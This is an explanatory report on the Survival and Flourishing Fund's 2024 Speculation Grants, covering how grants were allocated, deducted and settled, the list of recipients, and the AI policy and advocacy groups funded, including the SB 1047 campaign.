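# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants of 2024 and the AI policy groups they reached

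## How a Speculation Grant worked in 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects and evaluates applications from organizations concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and recommends to donors which ones to fund. Its chief donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped create Skype. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn funded. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, became a second funder in 2026. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", runs the application and evaluation process, and other bodies pay the grants. Charities mostly get their Speculation Grants from a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends gifts. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a company whose main client is Tallinn, runs SFF's software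 and pays grants to for-profit companies.

SFF's main grant round is the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Its evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, state how much each additional dollar to an applicant would be worth, starting with the first, rather than naming a single sum. Economists call this a marginal utility function. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the software, explains how the money is then divided in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), which announces a newer platform that uses the same method. Money goes to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most until that value drops to the runner-up's level, and then to both.

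For example, a Recommender might have $300,000 to divide between two applicants. The first dollar to applicant A is worth 1, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. The first dollar to applicant B is worth 0.5, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. A gets the first $200,000, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 0.5, matching B's first dollar. The two then split the remaining $100,000 equally, because the value falls at the same rate for both, so A ends with $250,000 and B with $50,000.

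Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders to determine how much of his money is allocated according to each one's judgment. In 2024 he could also adjust the final amounts, and the software added a simulated Recommender whose curves were the simple average of everyone else's. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the system favors applicants that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, even if the others disagree.

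A round takes six to eight months from announcement to recommendations. Speculation Grants began as a way for applicants to get money sooner. One person, a Speculator, approves the grant from a personal budget, and the grant is then judged in the next round.

### From application to payment

An applicant in 2024 had to complete three forms in order. The Long-Form Application came first, because the Rolling Application (one version for charities, another for companies) needed a link to it. After submitting the Rolling Application, the applicant received an email with an ID number to use in the Speculation Grant Application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) set a deadline of July 1 for all three. The fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* states that "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less."

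Any Speculator could then take up the request. SFF expected Speculators to tell one another their decisions, but none needed another's consent. Approval could take a week or much longer, or might never come. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the Speculators, and many stay anonymous. In February 2025, SFF published the names of 18, including Habryka, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

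Each Speculator decided how to choose grants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined at the start with a budget of $200,000, described his method in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022). He asked readers of his blog to pitch charities in as little as a paragraph. If he liked one, he would commit part of his budget, provided that the charity then applied formally to SFF and no other Speculator had already committed money to it. He planned to avoid AI risk, which he thought others at SFF covered well. He also wrote that SFF's rules limited him to tax-exempt charities in the United States or Britain, which ruled out political advocacy groups. By 2024, however, companies in four countries could apply, and the largest Speculation Grant in that year's round went to an advocacy group.

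Payment usually followed between three weeks and three months after approval.

### The deduction and the Speculator's budget

The next funding round subtracts an organization's Speculation Grant from the total it recommends for that organization and pays any remainder. An organization with a $50,000 grant and a $200,000 recommendation gets another $150,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the organization gets nothing more but keeps its $50,000, and later rounds do not deduct the extra $20,000. The Speculation Grant is therefore an advance on the round's money with a guaranteed minimum. A low recommendation may still harm the organization's reputation, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund cautions that a poor evaluation can hurt both the grantee and the Speculator.

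SFF calls the Speculator's record of a grant an "impact future". It later adds to the Speculator's budget according to how the round values the grant. The budget is only a spreadsheet entry, and the Speculator never receives any money. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the "Beta Institute", which leaves her with $150,000.

When the round comes, the software calculates what the first $50,000 for the Beta Institute is worth. The unit is the "first dollar": the most valuable dollar of Tallinn's that the round grants counts as $1, and every other dollar counts as that or less. In the example the $50,000 comes to $33,000 in first dollars. Tallinn next chooses a total sum for settling all the futures in the round, and SFF divides it among the grants in proportion to their value. Here he chooses three times their combined value, so Alice's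 future settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her new budget is

$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

Alice has therefore done well by guessing what the Recommenders would like. With a multiplier of three, she breaks even on a grant whose average dollar is worth a third of the round's best dollar, and gains if it is worth more. The multiplier depends on how much Tallinn contributes. If he contributes as much as the Speculators granted, the program as a whole stays the same size, and a Speculator's budget grows only if her grants are worth more per dollar than the program's average.

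The formula also favors small grants, though SFF does not mention this. A Recommender's curve normally falls, so the first $10,000 to a good organization scores higher per dollar than the first $100,000. A Speculator who cared only about the size of her budget would make small grants to many strong applicants. SFF does not require this, and Alice is free to fund things that the round is unlikely to value.

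In a comment on *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* (2022), SFF's notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader imagined a grant with a 10% chance of looking far better than all the others combined, but with enough potential for accidental harm to make it a bad bet for the world. If a future can never settle below zero, the Speculator gains when such a grant succeeds and loses only the original stake when it fails. The formula supports this worry. It values every grant against the round's best dollar, so one runaway success would shrink all the other values and take most of the settlement money. SFF's description puts a ceiling on a grant's value and mentions no penalty for harm. Reckless Speculators are restrained by their reputation and by SFF's statement that it may change the settlement process if it notices problems.

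SFF did guard against a more obvious conflict of interest, in which a Speculator who is also a Recommender would help to value their own grants. The software removes that person's curves before it values their futures. Of the six 2024 Recommenders who made their names public, four (Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman, Deger Turan and Nell Watson) also appear among the Speculators that SFF named in February 2025.

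### The eligibility rule and the three tracks

In 2024 SFF began requiring organizations that entered the S-Process to request a Speculation Grant, and it discarded applications that came without a request. Receiving a grant guaranteed that the Recommenders of all three tracks would consider the application, though SFF required them only to skim it. Speculators had until July 17, about two weeks after the applicants' deadline, to make grants that counted for the round.

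The Survival and Flourishing Fund called a Speculation Grant "a prerequisite" in one answer to applicants, but in another told Recommenders that they could evaluate applications without one if they wished. Some did, and nine organizations with no Speculation Grant received recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says that over 95% of evaluated applications in past rounds had a Speculation Grant, and that Recommenders rarely admit applications directly.

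This changed what a Speculation Grant meant. An organization approved on July 17 could expect its money between early August and mid-October. SFF planned to announce the round's own recommendations in September or October and pay them within three months, so a late Speculation Grant brought the money forward by a few months at best. It was more valuable for admitting the applicant to the round, which a small grant did as well as a large one. Missing the round also mattered more than it had before. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two general rounds in each year from 2020 to 2023 but only one in 2024. A grant from that year may therefore reflect an urgent need, or only one Speculator's view that the applicant deserved to be considered.

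The rule reduced the number of applications Recommenders received, but there were still too many. Mowshowitz, who served on the Freedom Track, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) that he had more than twice as many applications as in his first round in 2021, and did not have time to seriously investigate all the promising ones. Most applicants did not make his list, although they had already passed an earlier selection to reach him.

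The tracks were also new in 2024. SFF reasoned that freedom and fairness both matter to humanity's future with AI, but that a panel looking for consensus may neglect both because freedom is currently seen as right-leaning and fairness as left-leaning. It gave each value its own Recommenders who specifically espoused it, and said that neither track was meant to support the left or the right in general. Applicants could flag an application for a track, but all three panels could fund any eligible applicant.

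| Track | Recommenders | Planned budget | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $3–10 million | Work serving many values at once, as in earlier rounds |
| Freedom | 3 | $1–3 million | Free speech, privacy and other liberties; self-government of separate territories |
| Fairness | 3 | $1–3 million | A say for the global majority in AI; resistance to monopoly and discrimination |

SFF told Speculators to make grants as before but suggested they keep the new tracks in mind, since proposals that would have failed in earlier rounds now had a chance.

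### Growth and a dispute over the forms

The program was much smaller when it began. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* describes about 20 volunteers in 2022 with a combined budget of some $4 million. Their early grants ranged from $10,000 to $250,000, including $190,000 to a Language Model Safety Fund and $30,000 to the Maine School of Science and Mathematics, which a reader had pitched to Aaronson. By December 2022 the combined budget was about $10 million, after Tallinn doubled the Speculators' budgets in response to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with about $20 million. These figures show how much money Speculators had available, not how much they spent in a year. According to Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, Speculators approved over $8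 million in April and May 2026 alone, compared with $4.83 million on the entire list for the 2024 round.

Ashkie gave that number in reply to a complaint from Zach Stein-Perlman, a Recommender in 2026. Stein-Perlman argued in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the process served applicants and Recommenders badly. He wrote that the application was far too long, that decisions came five months after the deadline, and that applicants had to file another application explaining why they needed money quickly, "even if you don't", to be considered at all. Ashkie answered that the request is part of the same online form as the main application and that the question about urgency is optional. According to the form, applicants with no particular reason for haste should leave it blank.

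Ashkie is right about the paperwork in 2026, when the request was filed automatically with the main form. In 2024 the request was a separate form, so the complaint about another application would have been fair. The reply also doesn't address the odder requirement that an organization in no hurry must still have someone approve an expedited grant before it can be sure of being considered.

Ashkie defended the form's length as a filter. He argued that a shorter one would draw more low-effort submissions, and the 2026 round already had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid but still viewed SFF positively. He described the process as close to breaking down under more than 200 applications, even with Speculators filtering first. Habryka's platform, which opened in July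 2026, asks applicants to complete only four sections. It keeps a version of the Speculation Grant for projects that cannot wait. If a grantor has already given a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the next round allocates to it goes back into the grantor's budget.

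## The 71 grants and what the round added to them

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the results of the 2024 round as a table of 80 organizations. For each one, it lists the amounts recommended by the three tracks and the simulated average Recommender, followed by their total. A figure in parentheses after the total, marked †, is the Speculation Grant. For the Tarbell Fellowship, a program for journalists who cover AI, the entry is $520,000 ($10,000)†. The $520,000 total includes the $10,000 Speculation Grant.

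Seventy-one of the 80 organizations have a † figure, and these figures add up to $4,833,976. SFF reports this total only as two parts, $3.99 million that counted toward the round's recommendations and $0.85 million that went beyond them. Their sum matches the total, allowing for rounding.

The average grant was about $68,000, but the median was $20,000. The ten largest grants made up 68% of the money, and the 42 grants of $20,000 or less made up 13%.

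| Speculation Grant | Number | Total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000 or more | 10 | $3,310,000 | See the next table |
| $25,000 to $100,000 | 19 | $899,256 | Palladium Magazine; MSEP Project; AI Safety Info; Manifund; MATS Research; Alignment Research Center; Center for AI Safety; The Future Society; Technology Strategy Roleplay; Simplex; Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group; Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Safe AI Forum; Timaeus; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; SecureBio; Foundation for American Innovation; Rethink Priorities; SaferAI |
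| $20,000 | 19 | $380,000 | AI Risk Mitigation Fund; AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research; AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme; Apart Research; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative; Center for Law and AI Risk; CeSIA; Charter Cities Institute; Convergence: AI Clarity; Decode Research; Eisenstat Research Directions; FAR AI; Global Shield; Legal Safety Lab; Meaning Alignment Institute; Model Evaluation and Threat Research; SecureDNA; Simon Institute for Longterm Governance; Talos Network |
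| $15,000 to $19,720 | 2 | $34,720 | Psychosecurity Ethics; Blueprint Biosecurity |
| $10,000 | 21 | $210,000 | AGI Inherent Non-Safety; Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters; Apollo Research; Balsa Policy Institute; BERI-DMIP Collaboration; Center for AI Policy; Encode Justice; Foresight Institute; Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; Good Ancestors Policy; Impact Academy; Langsikt; Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; Longview Philanthropy; Oxford China Policy Lab; Pour Demain; Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute; Sentinel; Tarbell Fellowship; The AI Policy Institute; The Midas Project |

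The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, received 23% of all the money. The last column below shows what each of the ten largest recipients was due to get on top of its Speculation Grant.

| Organization | Field | Speculation Grant | Round's recommendation | Still to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | AI advocacy | $1,120,000 | $1,621,000 | $501,000 |
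| Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab, Australian National University (ANU) | Philosophy of AI | $480,000 | $32,000 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | The LessWrong forum and a conference venue | $420,000 | $513,500 | $93,500 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | Mathematics and philosophy | $260,000 | $53,000 | $0 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of AI capabilities | $230,000 | $586,000 | $356,000 |
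| Effective Institutions Project | AI governance research and advice | $210,000 | $145,000 | $0 |
| AI Futures Project | AI forecasting | $190,000 | $505,000 | $315,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Humanity's long-term prospects | $170,000 | $154,000 | $0 |
| Topos Institute | Applied mathematics | $120,000 | $213,000 | $93,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British policy think tank | $110,000 | $1,083,000 | $973,000 |

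Some of the 71 figures may cover more than one grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of early Speculation Grants has three entries for the Effective Institutions Project, whereas the 2024 table has one figure per organization. The fund says a Speculator typically had a budget of $400,000 in February 2025, less than any of the three largest grants. Either some Speculators had much larger budgets, or some of these figures combine grants from several Speculators.

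### Were the small grants entry tickets?

Many of the small Speculation Grants may have been made only to get applicants into the round. Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that an application needed at least $10,000 in Speculation Grants to enter automatically. No grant in the table is below $10,000, and 21 are exactly that amount, which would be expected if Speculators were mainly trying to secure entry for applicants.

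Small grants were also less common before the rule existed. The early list covers 20 organizations, with repeat grants to the same organization added together. Six of them (30%) received $20,000 or less, compared with 59% in 2024. The median on the early list was $53,500. The comparison is rough because the early list is short and includes several mathematics programs for students, for which $10,000 or $30,000 may have been useful on its own.

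The Recommenders thought that most of the organizations with small grants could use much more money. They recommended $7.39 million for the 42 organizations, nearly twelve times what the Speculators had given them. For the 29 organizations with larger grants, they recommended only 2.3 times what the Speculators had given. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had a $10,000 Speculation Grant and a recommendation of $522,000. The $10,000 probably wasn't any Speculator's estimate of how much Longview could use.

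The grants of exactly $20,000 fit the explanation less well, since $10,000 would have secured entry. Two Speculators might each have given $10,000, or one might have wanted to help a little beyond admission. SFF's budget adjustments also reward small grants, which gave Speculators a reason to make them even without the entry rule. For a few recipients, the money was substantial. Legal Safety Lab got $20,000 and a recommendation of $29,000, so the Speculation Grant was most of what it received. Psychosecurity Ethics, a project on psychological manipulation by AI, got $19,720, which looks more like an itemized budget than a token sum. Admission probably explains most of the $10,000 grants and some of the $20,000 ones.

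### What the round added

Under the deduction rule, the share of funding that the round added varied widely. Speculators had already supplied $1,120,000, or 69%, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's $1,621,000 recommendation, which left $501,000 for the round to pay. The Tarbell Fellowship had received only $10,000 of its $520,000, so the round added $510,000, or 98%. The ANU lab had already received $480,000 when the round recommended $32,000, so it kept the earlier money and received nothing more.

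The Survival and Flourishing Fund records the larger of the two figures on its running list of grants. The list therefore shows $480,000 for the ANU lab, and someone who read only that list could mistake the lab for a favorite of the 2024 round.

The round recommended $19.01 million in total, of which $3.99 million had already gone out as Speculation Grants and $15.02 million remained to be paid. Some Speculation Grants exceeded their recommendations, by $0.85 million in all, so SFF expected to distribute $19.86 million, compared with its earlier estimate of $5–15 million.

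The Main Track recommended $11.78 million, the Freedom Track $3.29 million and the Fairness Track $2.26 million. The first two went over their planned maximums. The simulated average Recommender accounted for the other $1.69 million. Three organizations received their whole recommendation from that average: The Future Society ($97,000), Pour Demain ($70,000) and Columbia University's History Lab ($27,000).

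Speculators had much less influence on the Fairness Track than on the other two. The nine organizations without a Speculation Grant received recommendations worth $2.02 million, none of it from the Main or Freedom Tracks. The Fairness Track recommended $1.87 million for eight of them, which was 83% of its total. The eight included the AI Objectives Institute, Brown University's AI Governance Lab and Emma Pierson, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The ninth was History Lab.

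The Fairness Recommenders thus mostly chose organizations that Speculators had not approved. They may have invited some of these to apply, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund allowed Recommenders to do so. Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track, calls the Speculation Grant requirement "a strong quality filter". The Fairness Track's choices suggest that the filter also reflected the Speculators' interests or whom they knew.

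### Seven grants the round valued below their size

Seven Speculation Grants were larger than the recommendations that followed.

| Organization | Speculation Grant | Recommendation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab, ANU | $480,000 | $32,000 | $448,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $260,000 | $53,000 | $207,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $210,000 | $145,000 | $65,000 |
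| Palladium Magazine | $100,000 | $42,000 | $58,000 |
| Technology Strategy Roleplay | $49,256 | $9,000 | $40,256 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $170,000 | $154,000 | $16,000 |
| AI Safety Info | $60,000 | $47,000 | $13,000 |

The excess totals $847,256, and the first two organizations account for more than three-quarters of it. The Speculators and the Recommenders nearly agreed on the last two.

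In these cases Speculators gave more than the Recommenders would have given from the money they had. This does not necessarily mean the Recommenders thought the work was poor, because a recommendation also depends on the size of the budget and on who else applied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates that with another $10 million, the ANU lab would have received $120,000 more. That would have brought its recommendation to $152,000, still less than a third of its Speculation Grant, so a tight budget explains only part of the gap.

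Recommenders also consider where else an organization can find money. Mowshowitz admired the work of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, but put a lower value on large contributions to it because he expected others to fund it. In a more extreme example from the previous round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $48,000 for the training program now called MATS Research, which already had an $885,000 Speculation Grant. Another program, Lightspeed Grants, had recommended almost $300,000 for it, and SFF took those awards into account to avoid overfunding. In the 2024 round, SFF recommended $639,000 for MATS. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was in a similar position in 2023, with a $600,000 Speculation Grant and a recommendation of $397,875.

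SFF counts money already paid as Speculation Grants toward each track's total, which may cause a further distortion. A Recommender who assigned the ANU lab its first $480,000 would have changed nothing for the lab, and might have had less left for others. That gives Recommenders a reason to mark down organizations that already have large grants. They didn't always do so, since the Main Track recommended $1,508,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

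Opinions about the seven differed even within the round. In his guide for donors, Mowshowitz gave his highest confidence rating to both the Effective Institutions Project and AI Safety Info, which makes videos about AI risk. He wrote that private information, which outsiders cannot check, had convinced him that the first had "scored some big wins", including better safety practices at a major AI lab. In SFF's table, an asterisk means that a Recommender publicly disowned a grant. Only the Charter Cities Institute has any asterisks. It has two, and the $119,000 recommended for it was well above its Speculation Grant.

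Results in later rounds were mixed. SFF's running list shows $523,000 for Technology Strategy Roleplay in 2026, compared with a recommendation of $9,000 in 2024. The Effective Institutions Project received over $1.8 million in 2026, in a round about three times as large as 2024's. But the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $85,000 in 2025 and $126,000 in 2026, so later panels also gave it much less than the Speculators' $260,000.

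Grantees' results would be better evidence than any panel's opinion, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't track what grantees do with their money. The settled values of the impact futures would also help, because they measure what a grant's dollars were worth on average, but the 2024 announcement doesn't include them.

### Gaps in the record

The list of 71 is almost certainly incomplete. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applicants with Speculation Grants to evaluate, so around 30 or more are missing, probably because SFF's table includes only organizations for which the round recommended something. At the $10,000 minimum, 30 missing grants would add $300,000 to the $4.83 million, and the true figure could be much higher. Seven is also a minimum for the number of grants that exceeded their recommendations, since any organization that had a Speculation Grant and then got nothing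 from the round would count too.

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, seems to be one of these. The group wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What did SFF or the funders you applied to or talked to* that it had "passed the speculation round", but it does not appear in the 2024 table. Niagara University, the Sentience Institute and the University of Louisville Foundation are on SFF's list of further funding opportunities but not in the main table. Two more entries on that list name only the charity that would handle the money, and they also appear to have no match in the table. SFF does not say whether any of these applicants had Speculation Grants.

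The "2024 grants" are those settled in the 2024 round, and the table doesn't give the date of any of them. It could include grants that Speculators made in 2023, too late for that year's second round, and it would leave out any approved after July 17, 2024, which were settled in the following round. SFF's separate page for Speculation Grants has only the 24 early entries, and the stated purposes are all "general support", so neither helps with the dates. SFF also warned in the announcement that some payments might fall through and that it might add others later.

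SFF doesn't name the Speculator behind any of the grants. Some of the Speculators it has publicly named lead organizations on the list: Habryka at Lightcone Infrastructure, David Kristoffersson at Convergence Analysis and Mowshowitz at Balsa. This does not show that any of them approved a grant to their own organization. SFF's description of the program includes only one rule on conflicts of interest, which applies to Speculators who are also Recommenders. In an earlier round, Recommenders declared their conflicts before the first meeting and could not fund the organizations concerned.

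## The policy and advocacy recipients

Of the 71 organizations that received Speculation Grants, 25 work mainly on policy or advocacy, meaning they advise governments, lobby, campaign, litigate, write standards or do governance research for policymakers. They received $1.84 million in Speculation Grants, 38% of the total, and were recommended for $6.84 million in the round. Excluding the Center for AI Safety Action Fund from both the group's Speculation Grants and the total lowers the group's share to 19%.

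In the last column below, "Average" means that the simulated average Recommender gave more than any track did.

| Organization | Work | Speculation Grant | Recommendation | Gave most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning and lobbying (5) | | $1,160,000 | $2,132,000 | |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying on AI | $1,120,000 | $1,621,000 | Main |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying Congress | $10,000 | $288,000 | Main |
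| AI Policy Institute | Opinion polls | $10,000 | $142,000 | Freedom |
| Encode Justice | Youth campaigns | $10,000 | $50,000 | Average |
| The Midas Project | Campaigns aimed at AI companies | $10,000 | $31,000 | Main |
| Policy institutes (16) | | $610,000 | $4,086,000 | |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British think tank | $110,000 | $1,083,000 | Main |
| Foundation for American Innovation | US think tank | $25,000 | $518,000 | Main |
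| Global Shield | Policy on global catastrophes | $20,000 | $424,000 | Freedom |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | United Nations policy | $20,000 | $364,000 | Main |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme | Cambridge University research | $20,000 | $280,000 | Fairness |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Research on China | $10,000 | $219,000 | Fairness |
| Langsikt | Norwegian think tank | $10,000 | $199,000 | Main |
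| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | US think tank | $30,000 | $183,000 | Freedom |
| Good Ancestors Policy | Australian policy group | $10,000 | $171,000 | Main |
| Effective Institutions Project | Governance research and advice | $210,000 | $145,000 | Freedom |
| Talos Network | Training for European policy careers | $20,000 | $123,000 | Freedom |
| The Future Society | AI governance | $50,000 | $97,000 | Average |
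| SaferAI | AI risk management, France | $25,000 | $95,000 | Average |
| Pour Demain | Swiss think tank | $10,000 | $70,000 | Average |
| Convergence: AI Clarity | Research on AI scenarios | $20,000 | $67,000 | Freedom |
| CeSIA | French Center for AI Safety | $20,000 | $48,000 | Freedom |
| Law and standards (4) | | $70,000 | $625,000 | |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Legal advocacy | $10,000 | $278,000 | Main |
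| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | Technical standards | $20,000 | $184,000 | Freedom |
| Center for Law and AI Risk | Legal research | $20,000 | $134,000 | Main |
| Legal Safety Lab | Legal advocacy in Europe | $20,000 | $29,000 | Main |

Eighteen of the 25 policy and advocacy groups received Speculation Grants of $20,000 or less, and four of the five campaigning groups received exactly $10,000, the minimum for automatic entry to the round. The large policy share among Speculation Grants therefore comes mostly from one recipient, the Action Fund. The Recommenders spread their money more evenly. The 25 groups received 36% of all the money recommended in the round, or 30% if the Action Fund is excluded from both totals.

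The Main Track gave policy and advocacy groups 37% of its money, and the Freedom Track gave them 40%. The Fairness Track gave them 16%, but that figure leaves out organizations without Speculation Grants. Including its $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab would raise the figure to 30%. The Freedom Track was the main supporter of eight of the groups. It had advertised free speech and privacy among its causes, but none of the eight works mainly on either.

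A few organizations could reasonably be counted as policy groups or left out. Palisade Research demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities partly so that policymakers will see them. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts that officials read, and the Safe AI Forum brings together scientists from China and the West. Counting all three as policy groups would raise the policy share of Speculation Grants to 48% and of recommendations to 45%. The table also omits the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister charity, which mainly does research, and Mowshowitz's Balsa Policy Institute, whose main subject is not AI.

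### The campaign for SB 1047

In 2024, the Action Fund and Encode Justice both worked on SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models and on companies that rent out the computing power to train them, and it would have set up a public computing cluster. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, lists both groups and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors, the term in California for outside groups that propose a bill or campaign for it. It also lists technology companies and labor organizations among the supporters, and a coalition of industry associations among the opponents.

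Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* gave the sponsors much of the credit for the bill's details and support. Alexander followed the campaign closely but was not neutral. He sympathized with the bill and was one of the six Recommenders on the Main Track, which recommended $1,508,000 for the Action Fund.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They called the decision a setback for responsible AI development and promised to keep working on legislation.

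How much SFF's money contributed to this campaign is unclear. The Action Fund's Speculation Grant was for general support and is undated, so some or all of it may have arrived while the bill was before the legislature. The $501,000 that the round added almost certainly came too late. Encode Justice had the same formal role as the Action Fund but received a Speculation Grant less than a hundredth the size, and Economic Security California Action does not appear in SFF's 2024 table.

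Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists the Action Fund's lobbying expenses as $490,000 in 2024 and $420,000 in 2025. These figures need checking against official filings. The page is machine-made, and it also attributes to the Action Fund 15 proposals that the Center for AI Policy appears to have submitted to congressional offices. If the 2024 figure is right, the Speculation Grant was more than twice what the Action Fund spent on lobbying that year.

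By 2026 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund publicly emphasized national security, describing its purpose as maintaining American leadership in AI and protecting against AI-related security threats. Its priorities include chip manufacturing, securing computing power and preventing malicious use. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, continued to work on state legislation and co-sponsored Wiener's narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

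### What charities can spend on lobbying

The Action Fund and the Center for AI Safety are separate organizations because of American tax law. The Center is a 501(c)(3), the tax code's category for charities, so its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A charity may lobby, but not as a substantial part of its work, and it may not support or oppose candidates for office. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby for its cause without limit, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

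"Substantial" is vague, so the law lets most charities choose a formula instead. Under the formula, a charity's yearly lobbying limit is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes that year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. The charity can spend at most a quarter of its limit on urging the public to contact legislators.

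The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4), needed about $1.6 million a year. If it had been a charity and all of that spending had counted, its lobbying limit would have been

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $5,000 = $230,000,

with no more than $57,500 of it for appeals to the public.

Much policy work falls outside these limits. Asking a legislator to vote for a bill is lobbying, but explaining the risks of AI to the legislator's staff generally isn't, and neither is publishing a balanced study of the bill. A think tank can therefore operate as a charity or under another charity's legal status, while an organization that exists to pass a particular law usually can't.

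The limits also affect who can fund these groups. A private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying must pay a tax. A donor-advised fund can give to a 501(c)(4) only for charitable purposes and must supervise how the group spends the money, and many funds refuse for that reason. A former Center for AI Policy employee estimates in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025) that these obstacles make about 38% of American giving unavailable to these groups. Individuals who don't need the tax deduction can give directly.

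SFF's payments to 501(c)(4) groups are unusual. *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application* told applicants that recipients had to be 501(c)(3) organizations or their foreign equivalents because other grants would be difficult to make. Yet the 2024 table lists the Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy as direct recipients. SFF does not explain how it made these grants. Tallinn could have paid the groups himself or through SFC, which is a company and does not have to follow the rules for charities.

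The round recommended $1.91 million for those two groups, 10% of its total. For the whole field of AI safety, the former employee is 90% confident that the share is between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave the author a best guess of 2.5%, or around $20 million a year. Both estimates are rough, because donors don't publish every grant, and the author is arguing for more advocacy. But the author's review of public grants found that few other AI safety funders had given money to 501(c)(4) groups. It found no such grants from Longview Philanthropy or the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which pass money on to other organizations. SFF recommended over $500,000 for each of them in 2024, and money it sends through them is less likely to reach a lobbying group than money it gives directly.

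### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It aimed to persuade Congress to pass binding safety rules for the most advanced AI systems. The first version of its model bill, published in April 2024, proposed a licensing system. A 2025 revision, meant to appeal more to Republicans, relied on mandatory private audits, with a small government office that could block a system if an audit was inadequate. The model bill also covered legal liability, AI chip monitoring and emergency powers.

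Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, reported its results in a May 2025 appeal for donations. Its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. The center had publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, including one on screening synthetic DNA orders for which it was the only listed endorser. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks.

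Outsiders can't verify the strongest of these claims because Green-Lowe kept the names of the three offices confidential, as is customary in Washington. The former employee was more cautious, writing that "we don't really know" whether the work had an impact and that the center was mainly building relationships for later.

By the time of the appeal, the center had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. At that rate, its 2024 Speculation Grant of $10,000 would have covered a little over two days, and the full $288,000 recommendation about two months. Green-Lowe hoped for more funding from SFF in 2025, but didn't expect payment before September or October. He also wrote that SFF had announced it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4) groups.

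Other donors had already turned Green-Lowe down. They included Open Philanthropy (then the largest funder of AI safety), Longview, and Scott Alexander, whose track had recommended $185,000 for the center only months before. According to Green-Lowe, none offered a specific criticism of the center's work. Some said they had better opportunities, some no longer believed in politics as a route to AI safety, and some had heard from others that the center was not worth funding.

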